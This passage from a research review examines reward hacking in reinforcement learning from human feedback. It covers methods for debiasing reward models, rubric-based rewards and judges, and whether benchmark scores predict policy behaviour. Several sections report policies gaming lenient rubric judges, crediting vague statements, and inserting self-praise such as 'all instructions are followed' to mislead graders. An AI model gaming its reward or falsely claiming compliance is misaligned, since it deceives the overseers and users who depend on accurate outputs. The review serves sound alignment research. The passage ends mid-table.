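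where $R_1$ is the reward model under attack, $R_2$ is another reward model, and $\lambda$ is usually above 1. This reward applies only if $R_1$ scores the answer above its average for ordinary answers to the prompt. The attacker therefore looks for answers that $R_1$ likes and $R_2$ strongly dislikes.

Bukharin and colleagues keep the answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly, label them as rejected, and pair each with a better-than-average ordinary answer. They add about 1,000 such pairs and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, and reinforcement learning against the new models could run for three times as many steps as usual without visible reward hacking.

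The labels come from disagreement between models, and no human checks them. In a test with a gold reward model, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 for the attacker's answers but only −0.05 for ordinary ones. Disagreement is therefore a good sign of a bad answer only when it is extreme.

Bukharin and colleagues tried RRM's swapped answers as attacks on 128 prompts, and none exposed these errors. But their own attack misses any cue that both reward models have learned. Two models trained on the same preference pairs will probably both favour length, so a long answer won't make them disagree much. Attacks seem better suited to errors specific to one model, and augmentation to errors that come from the data.

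### A separate output for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, changed the reward model itself. In training, the sum of its quality reward $r^Q$ and its length reward $r^L$ has to predict the labels:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\big[r^Q(x,y_w) + r^L(x,y_w)\big] - \big[r^Q(x,y_l) + r^L(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

A further term pushes the length reward to correlate with the answer's length $L$ and the quality reward not to, with $\rho$ standing for correlation:

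$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

Only $r^Q$ then guides the policy. Chen and colleagues report that this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. Under both PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm, policies trained this way also scored better at a given length than policies trained with length penalties or capped rewards, even though the researchers used more computation to tune those alternatives.

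Removing the correlation is not the same as removing the bias, as the earlier table of 100 answers shows. Accurate answers there were usually long, but quality depended on accuracy alone. Let $C$ be +1 for an accurate answer and −1 for an inaccurate one, and let $L$ be +1 for a long answer and −1 for a short one. The correlation between $C$ and $L$ is 0.6, so a perfect reward, $r = C$, would violate ODIN's condition. The training objective instead favours this split:

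$$r^Q = C - 0.6L, \qquad r^L = 0.6L$$

The two parts add up to $C$, so they predict the labels perfectly. $r^Q$ is uncorrelated with length, and $r^L$ is perfectly correlated with it. But once developers discard $r^L$, the remaining reward scores a short accurate answer 1.6 and a long accurate answer 0.4. The method has created a bias against long answers, even though the labels contained no length bias. This may partly explain why ODIN's policies wrote the shortest answers in both the RRM and Crome experiments.

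*Beyond Reward Hacking* extends the approach to any cue that someone can name and measure by penalizing statistical dependence between the cue and the reward. It justifies the penalty by arguing that a counterfactually invariant reward must be independent of the cue. This is true in the paper's causal graph, but not for the 100 answers. Padding an answer does not change its accuracy, so a reward for accuracy is invariant to length. The reward still correlates with length because knowledgeable writers give answers that are both longer and more accurate.

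### Finding the good features inside the model

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) introduce a method called CARD in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They assume that hidden features generate each text, and that someone can measure a stand-in for the spurious cue. Some of the hidden features depend on this stand-in and the others do not. They prove that if the stand-in affects the dependent features strongly enough, a model that reproduces the distribution of the data will recover the independent features, possibly in different coordinates, without losing information about them or mixing in the dependent ones. CARD then trains a reward model on the recovered features alone.

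The guarantee depends on what counts as a good feature. CARD keeps only features independent of the cue, so in the table of 100 answers it would discard accuracy along with length.

Another theorem doesn't require a stand-in, but it does require several labellers whose rewards depend linearly on the hidden features. The method recovers the features that all the labellers share. These are the right ones if every labeller uses every good feature and no spurious feature influences every labeller. If all the labellers like long answers, the method treats length as a good feature.

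Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a named cue, using the small, old language models BERT and GPT-2. They added the phrase "Yes, you are right." mostly to correct answers in training, then varied how often it accompanied correct answers in testing. CARD's worst accuracy across these tests was 63%, compared with 54% for the invariance penalty and 47% for an ordinary reward model.

CausalRM, from Yang and colleagues, splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into a causal part, which determines the reward, and a non-causal part. Together, the two parts must be able to reconstruct the original representation. A small extra network, called an adversary, is trained to predict preferences from the non-causal part, and training changes that part to make the predictions fail. The method requires neither a named cue nor information about individual labellers.

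On maths, CausalRM ranked 70.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 69.3% for the invariance penalty, 68.8% for ODIN and 67.9% for an ordinary reward model. After PPO, the policy trained with CausalRM answered 74.0% of questions correctly, compared with 67.8% for the policy trained with the ordinary model. Yang and colleagues also added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected answers in a dialogue dataset. This lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7.

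It is not obvious why this works, because nothing in the training marks a cue as spurious. If length helps to predict the labels, the adversary can use it, so training should remove length from the non-causal part. Because the representation must be reconstructed, training would then favour keeping length in the causal part, where it can affect the reward. Yet in the experiments, removing the adversary made the reward vary about four times as much with length. Yang and colleagues prove that their method can recover the causal part, but only under conditions that include a form of invariance.

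### A bonus for answering the prompt

Lu and colleagues strengthen a useful signal, how well an answer reflects its prompt, without specifying the spurious cues. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from an answer, using 20,000 prompts with four answers each. Answers to the same prompt share a subject but differ in length and tone, so the decoder should rely on the subject. The reconstruction error $s$ measures how poorly an answer reflects its prompt.

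The reward model trains with this error as an offset:

$$-\log \sigma\big([r_w - r_l] + k\,[s_w - s_l]\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score, $w$ and $l$ mark the chosen and rejected answers, and $k$ sets the weight on the reconstruction error $s$. Suppose labellers choose each of two answers half the time, and the answers' weighted errors $ks$ are 3 and 2. The expression in the outer brackets must then be zero, so the reward model has to score the answer with the smaller error one point higher. After training, the model is used without the offset $ks$, but it still scores that answer one point higher. Its score is therefore an ordinary reward minus $k$ times the reconstruction error.

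In tests, the decoder's error was lower for the original answer than for a longer or more sycophantic rewrite 87.7% of the time. It did no better than chance (48.7%) at distinguishing chosen from rejected answers. The signal therefore adds information that the labels lack, but it is almost no help in judging which on-topic answer is better.

This is the only method from 2026 described here whose developers compared it with RRM. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for reward models built from the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2.

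| | 2B: ordinary | RRM | Lu | 9B: ordinary | RRM | Lu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8 | 96.4 | 96.9 | 96.4 | 97.2 | 94.7 |
| Chat Hard | 54.8 | 57.2 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| Safety | 83.2 | 68.9 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 81.0 | 88.2 |
| Reasoning | 66.2 | 79.5 | 71.6 | 82.9 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Average of categories | 75.5 | 75.5 | 76.6 | 83.1 | 84.4 | 85.4 |
| All items pooled | 72.5 | 75.5 | 74.5 | 83.2 | 85.9 | 86.8 |

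Lu and colleagues' newer method scores about one point higher than RRM on the category average at both model sizes, and the whole lead comes from Safety. RRM is better on Reasoning at both sizes, and better overall at 2B when every item counts equally. The comparison also slightly favours Lu and colleagues' method, because they report it at its best-performing $k$ but ran RRM with its published settings.

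Both methods score below the ordinary model on Safety. Refusals contain little about the prompt's subject, so the reconstruction error penalises them. To reduce this effect, Lu and colleagues do not apply the offset to the most extreme 7% or so of training pairs. In best-of-8 selection, which did not include RRM, their method raised the length-controlled win rate only from 48.3% to 49.9%.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

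A developer can also adjust an existing reward model's scores without retraining it. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang et al., 2024) estimates how much of each score comes from length. For each answer, the method fits a straight line relating reward to length among answers of similar length, giving more weight to those closest in length. An answer half as far away as the furthest one in the group gets a weight of $(1 - 0.5^3)^3 = 0.67$. Further rounds of fitting reduce the influence of outliers. The corrected score is the original reward minus the reward the line predicts for an answer of that length.

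This method needs only a set of scored answers, with no training or new labels. But it has the same problem as ODIN. Among the 100 answers, a perfect reward averages 0.6 for long answers and −0.6 for short ones, so subtracting those averages gives $C - 0.6L$ again.

Fein and colleagues avoid this by measuring the effect of length on answers that are equally correct. They take correct maths solutions and longer versions of the same solutions, and record the reward model's final internal state, a vector $h$, for each. The difference between the average vectors for long and short solutions, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ that represents verbosity. They then remove that direction from the state of every answer the model scores:

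$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes it completely. If the reward is a weighted sum of the state's components, $r = w \cdot h$, the correction changes the reward by

$$-\alpha\,(w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$$

The sign of $w \cdot p$ shows whether the model rewarded or penalised verbosity, so the same procedure can correct either error. If the directions for accuracy and verbosity are orthogonal, a reward for accuracy alone has $w \cdot p = 0$, and the procedure leaves it unchanged.

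On the varied answers in RewardBench 2, this correction cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 for the old DeBERTa model, which favoured long answers. For a newer Skywork model, it raised the correlation slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. The newer model gave longer answers higher rewards overall but penalised extra length when correctness stayed the same. A method that only removed the correlation would have lowered the newer model's rewards for long answers and increased the penalty on extra length.

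Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction and did not change with a similar one for hedging. Removing a direction can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour statements of high confidence when an answer is right. Full removal of the confidence directions doubled this relationship in one Skywork model, from a correlation of 0.18 to 0.39, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. (In Fein and colleagues' own best-of-64 test, their length correction did better than Huang and colleagues'.)

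### When augmentation is the better choice

The methods place different demands on a developer:

| Method | What it changes | Must someone name the cue? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Training pairs | No | A varied set of prompts |
| Crome | Training pairs | No | An oracle that can list and edit causal attributes |
| Pairs against named biases | Training pairs | Yes | A model to add each bias |
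| Paraphrase consistency | Training data and loss | No | Paraphrases that keep the meaning |
| Attacks | Training pairs | No | Another reward model and reinforcement learning |
| ODIN | Outputs and loss | Yes (length) | Nothing beyond preference pairs |
| Invariance penalty | Loss | Yes | A measurement of the cue |
| CARD | Input to the reward model | Yes, in the tested version | A measured cue that varies enough |
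| CausalRM | Internal representation and loss | No | Good and spurious features that can be separated |
| Prompt reconstruction | Loss | No | Several answers per prompt |
| Length calibration | Finished scores | Yes (length) | A set of scored answers |
| Linear probe | Internal state at scoring time | Yes | Matched answers with and without the cue |

For a single known cue such as length or hedging, few methods are better than the linear probe. It needs no retraining and lowers accuracy only slightly, and a developer can check its effect directly. Generating and filtering hundreds of thousands of rewrites to fix one measurable bias would be wasteful, and the rewrites might not fix it.

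Augmentation makes more sense when nobody knows which cues the reward model has learned. Other methods that don't require naming a cue are also options, but most of them add little information about what makes one on-topic answer better than another. Training on paraphrases teaches the model only that wording shouldn't matter, and prompt reconstruction rewards an answer for being on topic even if it is wrong. Crome's rewrites add judgements about accuracy, completeness and other qualities, which helps if the oracle judges them well. None of the papers on these other methods compares its results with Crome's, so the case for Crome rests on this difference in information rather than on a direct test.

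Crome also requires a capable oracle. By Srivastava and colleagues' estimate, the rewrites will rarely be too expensive. The oracle's capability matters more than the price, since a weaker oracle roughly halved Crome's lead over RRM. For a developer without a good oracle, RRM is a cheaper form of augmentation, but its safety results are mixed, so the developer should check safety separately before using it.

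## What changes when answers are rewarded against a rubric directly?

Crome uses rubrics only to write training pairs. The reward model that learns from those pairs scores answers without seeing a rubric, so nobody can tell from its scores why one answer scored higher than another. A developer can instead use the rubric during policy training. A language model judge checks each new answer against the criteria, and a formula turns its verdicts into a reward.

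A rubric lists the reasons for preferring an answer, so no model has to infer them from labellers' choices. But the policy now trains against the rubric and the judge that applies it, and it can exploit mistakes in either.

### From a list of criteria to a score

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) first have a strong language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, using a reference answer. The model labels each criterion as essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9). Pitfalls are worded positively, such as "avoids misinformation", so an answer earns credit for avoiding them.

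During training, the policy writes 16 answers to a prompt. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether each answer meets each criterion. If $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

GRPO then makes answers more likely if they score above the average of their group of 16. Here is an invented rubric for the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?":

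| Criterion | Weight | "Six minutes for a soft yolk, or ten for a firm one." | "Ten minutes gives a firm yolk. Cool the egg in cold water." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives about six minutes for a soft yolk | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Gives about ten minutes for a firm yolk | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Suggests cooling the egg in cold water | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Avoids false claims about boiling eggs | 0.9 | Met | Met |
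| Reward | | 2.6/2.9 = 0.90 | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 |

Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. They also tried implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10.

The example shows why a rubric might resist spurious cues. Adding twenty words of harmless filler to the six-minute answer leaves its reward at 0.90, because no criterion mentions length. A reward model that had learned the conditional shortcut would score the padded version higher.

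The rubric removes the direct arrow from length to reward, but length can still affect the reward indirectly. A longer answer has room to meet more criteria. For example, adding a sentence about cold water would raise the six-minute answer's reward to 1.0, whether or not the user wanted the tip. The judge might also be more likely to accept a long, polished answer.

### What policies gain from rubric rewards

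Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in separate runs on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. They compared rubric rewards with a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In relative terms, rubric rewards with implicit aggregation improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so the HealthBench gain may include some exploitation of the judge. The multiple-choice result is less exposed to this problem.

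In another experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone adds 7.8 points, and a rubric alone adds 8.1. Together they add 12.0, so a good part of the benefit comes from telling the judge what a right answer contains, in whatever form.

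Gunjal and colleagues also tried one generic list of criteria for every prompt, and it did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Crome's experiments left open whether a fixed list of sensible attributes would be enough. This result suggests it would not, at least when the list itself supplies the reward.

None of these comparisons includes a trained reward model, but the one in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of judge errors, the checklist judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but trained better policies. Viswanathan and colleagues want each checklist item to be objective and to cover a single aspect of quality, because crediting a bad answer often harms reinforcement learning more than rejecting a good one. They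 got more objective checklists when the model writing them could see candidate answers as well as the prompt.

### Reward models that read a rubric

A trained reward model can also take a rubric as part of its input. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) have a language model compare the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt and write a rubric from the differences, made up of hard rules (explicit constraints) and principles (less tangible qualities). They use these rubrics to train Rubric-RM, which beats reward models of similar size by 8.4% across several benchmarks.

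Comparing the two answers is risky because it uses the same preference data that misleads ordinary reward models. If the chosen answer won because it was longer, the language model may list thoroughness as a criterion, and the rubric would then reward length too.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, raise the related objection that rubrics written from a comparison can miss requirements that both answers meet or both violate. Their system, ReVeR, writes each rubric from the instruction alone. They compared its rubrics with expert-written ones using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of expert criteria a rubric includes with the share of its own criteria that match an expert's. ReVeR scored 32.1 on chat prompts and 46.3 on instruction-following prompts. The better of two systems trained on comparisons scored 23.6 and 34.9.

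They then trained ReVeR's rubric writer further, rewarding it whenever its rubric ranked a preferred answer above a rejected one. Agreement with the experts fell to 27.0 and 38.1. Some rubrics lost explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and gained generic qualities, such as accuracy. The rubrics predicted preferences on the same prompts almost exactly as well as before. Training on preference labels can evidently make a rubric less faithful to the task even when the rubric writer never sees an answer.

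*Chasing the Tail* (2025) keeps the comparisons but changes which answers are compared. It argues that reward errors matter most among the highest-scoring answers, which fits Shapira and colleagues' result that best-of-N depends almost entirely on the top few percent of answers. The proposed rubrics therefore have to distinguish among great and diverse answers. The ICLR version reports that these rubrics substantially reduce overoptimization.

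### A judge that gives credit too easily

Rubric judges err mostly by giving credit too easily, and policies learn to exploit this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and separately with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then had three frontier models regrade the answers and measured, at each checkpoint, how many of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three.

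| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still improving at the end of training.

Most often, judges marked a two-part criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one part. They also accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the precise claim, or inferred a claim that the answer never made. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls a similar error "Vacuous Credit", in which a generic statement earns the same reward as the information or action the rubric requires. Under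 GRPO, an answer that omits a required action can then match or outscore one that includes it.

A better judge may not always prevent reward hacking. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which policies hacked ordinary judges of every size tested. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the policy's answers also fooled the gold judge meant to catch hacking.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make a weak judge harder to exploit. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to regrade the model's answers on a separate benchmark. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%.

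To counter reward hacking, *Rubric Dropout* leaves a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at every step. All the answers to a prompt lose the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. Suppose one answer leads another by a full point, and half the criteria are dropped. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, it becomes 0 or 1 at random, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If it comes from four criteria worth 0.25 each, the average is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.25, assuming independent draws. A trick that satisfies a single criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than a broad improvement. The paper offers this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

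Between steps 400 and 600, dropping about half the criteria raised Claude's average score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The peak scores were much closer, at 31.2% and 31.5% in medicine, so a developer who could afford a strong judge to find the peak would gain much less from dropout. Dropout slows the decline after the peak but doesn't stop it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it.

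### Answers that vouch for themselves

A policy can also raise its score by claiming to have met the rubric. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, describes training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. In early experiments, the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge.

He and colleagues trained the judge on human verdicts, which raised its F1 agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728. They also added two criteria to every rubric: the answer must be free of artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and its last sentence must be complete. They report that the added criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they give examples rather than counts. The share of answers that met every criterion on their own benchmark rose from 51.4% to 58.1%.

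Liu and Wang counted how often a policy explicitly claimed to have followed its instructions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using several rubric-based reward models, and tested it on 541 prompts from IFEval, whose instructions a program can check. The policy made such a claim in one answer before training and in 56 after training with Rubric-ARM, a reward model that reads and compares pairs of answers. The share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4% under strict checking. Its score on Arena-Hard, where a model judges open-ended answers, rose from 52.9 to 62.0, though most of the gain disappeared after a correction for style.

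ReVeR's judge can run code. In one example, the instruction was to use the letter p at least 15 times. A short program counted 16 in one answer and 13 in the other, while Rubric-ARM, which can't run code, preferred the answer with 13. An answer's claim to have followed the instruction can't change the program's count, and policies trained with ReVeR claimed compliance in at most two answers. But code can't be the whole explanation, because Rubric-RM can't run code either, and the policy trained with it made only one such claim.

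Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known weaknesses in a judge to learn when a policy discovers them (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). They added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer contained a chosen cue, such as self-praise or a particular format. They did eight training runs with one cue each. The policy began exploiting the cue after 68 to 478 steps in six runs and never did in the other two.

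The policy tended to exploit cues sooner if they had accompanied good answers early in training. On the instruction-following data, it exploited certain favoured words from step 116, and early answers with those words were slightly more likely to succeed at the task. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and the policy exploited it only from step 478. This pattern rests on only six cases, but it suggests that a policy can pick up a spurious correlation from its own answers, even without a preference dataset.

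Self-praise was still harmful even though it emerged late. In the medical runs, the policy's HealthBench score was 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted cue, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a bad answer. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the capital would give this answer full marks. A criterion can also be too vague, such as one that asks for a definition of convergence without stating what a correct definition must contain.

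RubricArmor looks for such gaps before training begins. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, a second confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. The method resembles Bukharin and colleagues' attacks on reward models, but its repairs are readable sentences.

The repaired rubrics ranked 77.1% of answer pairs correctly, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the *Chasing the Tail* method. A version that wrote answers without trying to exploit the rubric reached 72.8%, so the attempts to exploit it seem to improve accuracy. In policy training, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 settings.

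Mahmoud and colleagues suggest why gaps are so common. They sorted nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong.

The effect appears even with the stronger training judge. When the three frontier models graded medical answers with the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy to the original on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. A preference for long answers among the frontier models can't explain this reversal, since it would have favoured the trained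 policy.

### Buying back a missed decision

The weighted sum lets an answer make up for a serious omission with minor points. In the egg example, the answer that omits soft yolks still earns 0.66. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines this problem in medical advice using two measures. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each prompt. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria for the most important decision, such as whether a referral to emergency care is clear.

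Training Qwen3-4B with a weighted-sum rubric reward raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. The trained model answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for that prompt.

The incentive was visible before training, when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers. Adding the name of a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

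They then tried several remedies:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric, the paper's method, rewrites the criteria as two to five groups. An answer earns a group's credit only if it meets all the group's criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. If the two yolk criteria formed a group, the egg answer without a soft-yolk time would also lose the credit for its firm-yolk time, and its reward would fall from 0.66 to 0.41.

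Grouping also changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose the policy gives the soft-yolk time in only 10% of its answers, independently of the firm-yolk time. Under the weighted sum, always adding the firm-yolk time instead of never adding it raises the average reward by 0.24. With grouping, the same change raises it by only 0.06, because the group still usually fails. The policy then gains more by learning to give the soft-yolk time.

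The length result matters for any method that treats length as the spurious cue to remove. Answers were 42% shorter under the lower limit but hardly more appropriate. The policy was earning reward by meeting easy criteria, and the extra length was a by-product.

Gunjal and colleagues had already favoured implicit aggregation, which gives one overall score for the whole rubric, and in medicine it matched ProRubric without any regrouping. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the simpler alternatives recovered at most 3.2. Every remedy in the table still left the policy far below the untrained model on appropriateness. Changing only how the criteria combine recovers between a third and two fifths of the loss. Incomplete criteria, the explanation Mahmoud and colleagues propose, could explain much of the rest.

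Combining the criteria more strictly also helped Meta's model. When He et al. rewarded an answer only if it met every criterion, the model's benchmark average was 58.1%, compared with 53.6% when the reward was the fraction of criteria met. But the model did better with the fractional reward on instructions carried over from earlier turns of a conversation, scoring 64.4% compared with 56.4%.

### Rubrics in current models

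There is little public evidence about whether deployed models are trained with rubric rewards. Meta's paper shows that a large developer has trained a large model this way, but it doesn't say whether any released model was.

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, uses rubrics differently. Its method, ARGO, uses reinforcement learning to turn an existing reward model into a readable rubric. If that rubric is faithful to the reward model, developers could find a criterion that favours flattery before they train any policy on the reward model.

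## Can a benchmark score show that reward hacking has been reduced?

Scoring a reward model on a benchmark, like turning it into a readable rubric, checks it before any policy has been optimised against it. RewardBench and its successors contain answers that researchers collected in advance. Training pushes a policy towards answers that one particular reward model scores highly, and these may look nothing like the answers in the benchmark. A rise in benchmark accuracy is therefore evidence about reward hacking only if it predicts what the optimised policy will do.

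### One set of answers for the test, another in use

A reward model's measured accuracy depends on the answer pairs used to test it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning uses the reward model only to score the policy's current answers to the training prompts. If these prompts and answers differ much from the benchmark's, the measured accuracy may be misleading. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats this as a distribution shift, in which good predictions on one distribution do not guarantee good predictions on another.

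Shapira and colleagues' formula implies that the highest-scoring answers matter most under best-of-N selection. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Whether or Where?* that at N = 64 about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of scores, which contribute very little to an average over ordinary pairs.

The distribution of the reward model's errors also matters. Independent, normally distributed errors only slow the rise in quality, as in the earlier example of a worthless length cue. If very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, quality can rise at first and then fall back to the level of a randomly chosen answer. If the errors are largest for bad answers, quality can fall below that level. In one simulation, the scores had a ranking accuracy of 83% even though larger N eventually made the selected answers worse.

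Real reward models did better than these examples might suggest. Gui and colleagues found that quality rarely declined, and did so only in code generation. Their own statistic, computed only from the highest-scoring answers, was about as good as ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting where a cap on N would help. Much of this data had only 32 answers per prompt, so it can't rule out declines at larger N.

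### How well does accuracy predict the policy?

Ivison and colleagues (2024), whose results Lamparth and colleagues summarise, scored four reward models on RewardBench and trained a 13-billion-parameter policy against each with PPO. The reward model with the highest score, 79.8, produced the policy with the lowest average on later tests, and one that scored 73.6 produced the best. These results only suggest that a higher RewardBench score need not produce a better policy, because the policies' averages differed by only 1.2 points, each came from a single run, and the KL penalty was not the same in every run.

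Wen, Lou and colleagues ran a more systematic test in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024). They trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimised a policy against each. Then they measured how far each policy fell short, using another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the policy's result was 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO.

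If both quantities were normally distributed, the correlation of 0.75 would mean that the more accurate of two reward models gives the better policy about 78% of the time, and the correlation of 0.61 would mean about 72%. Accuracy is therefore useful for discarding bad reward models, but less useful for comparing RRM with Crome, because the label noise probably made the ten models differ more than two good methods do. Wen and colleagues also found that reward models of similar accuracy can lead to quite different policies.

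Malik and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with RewardBench 2. Its scores predict best-of-N results well, but they say high accuracy is necessary and not sufficient for good PPO results. A reward model can do badly when the policy comes from a different model family, so they advise developers to copy the top model's training recipe rather than simply download the model. The RRM and Crome papers avoid this mismatch in their main policy tests because the reward model and the policy both start from Gemma-2-9b-it. Their gains might be smaller with another policy.

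A benchmark can also understate an improvement. Shen and colleagues' swapped pairs helped the policy more than you would expect from the small gain in ranking accuracy.

One response is to choose the benchmark's metrics by how well they predict the results of training. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) computed 12 metrics in 12 domains and compared them with people's preferences between policies trained with different reward models. Choosing metrics this way should improve predictions for similar training runs, but it doesn't show how a policy earned its reward.

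### When one bias replaces another

*Reward Bias Substitution*, by Lamparth and colleagues, examines what happens after a developer corrects a known bias. Suppose a reward model favours both length and confident wording. If the developer removes only its preference for length, the policy may exploit its preference for confident wording instead.

Some corrections target a single attribute. The standard example fits the reward as a weighted sum of listed attributes on a fixed set of answers, then subtracts the targeted attribute's part of that sum from the reward. If the developer checks the correction by repeating the fit on the same answers, the attribute's weight will be zero by construction, so the check always passes.

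To classify a correction, one trains a policy on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, with the same KL penalty. The classes depend on how true quality differs between the two policies, and on whether any spurious attribute other than the targeted one has changed:

| True quality | No other spurious attribute changes | Another spurious attribute changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
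| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Another label, audit-distribution sensitivity, applies when the class depends on which fixed answers the developer used to estimate the correction. For example, a length correction fitted to human labels might succeed while one fitted to a language model's labels fails.

### Four policies with the same benchmark score

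The main theorem states that no score computed on fixed answers can distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the benchmark's makers know the true quality of every answer. The proof constructs one example of each outcome, and all four have identical benchmark results.

Let each answer have a length $L$, a confidence $F$ and a quality $Q$, all measured on a standard scale. The original reward is $L + F + Q$, and the corrected reward is $F + Q$. The three attributes are independent in the benchmark's answers. The four examples use the same benchmark and the same two rewards, so each reward gets the same benchmark score in all four. The examples differ only in how length correlates with confidence and quality in the starting policy's answers.

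Rewarding length also promotes traits that correlate with length. With $\beta = 1$, removing length from the reward lowers the policy's average confidence and average quality, each by its correlation with length.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
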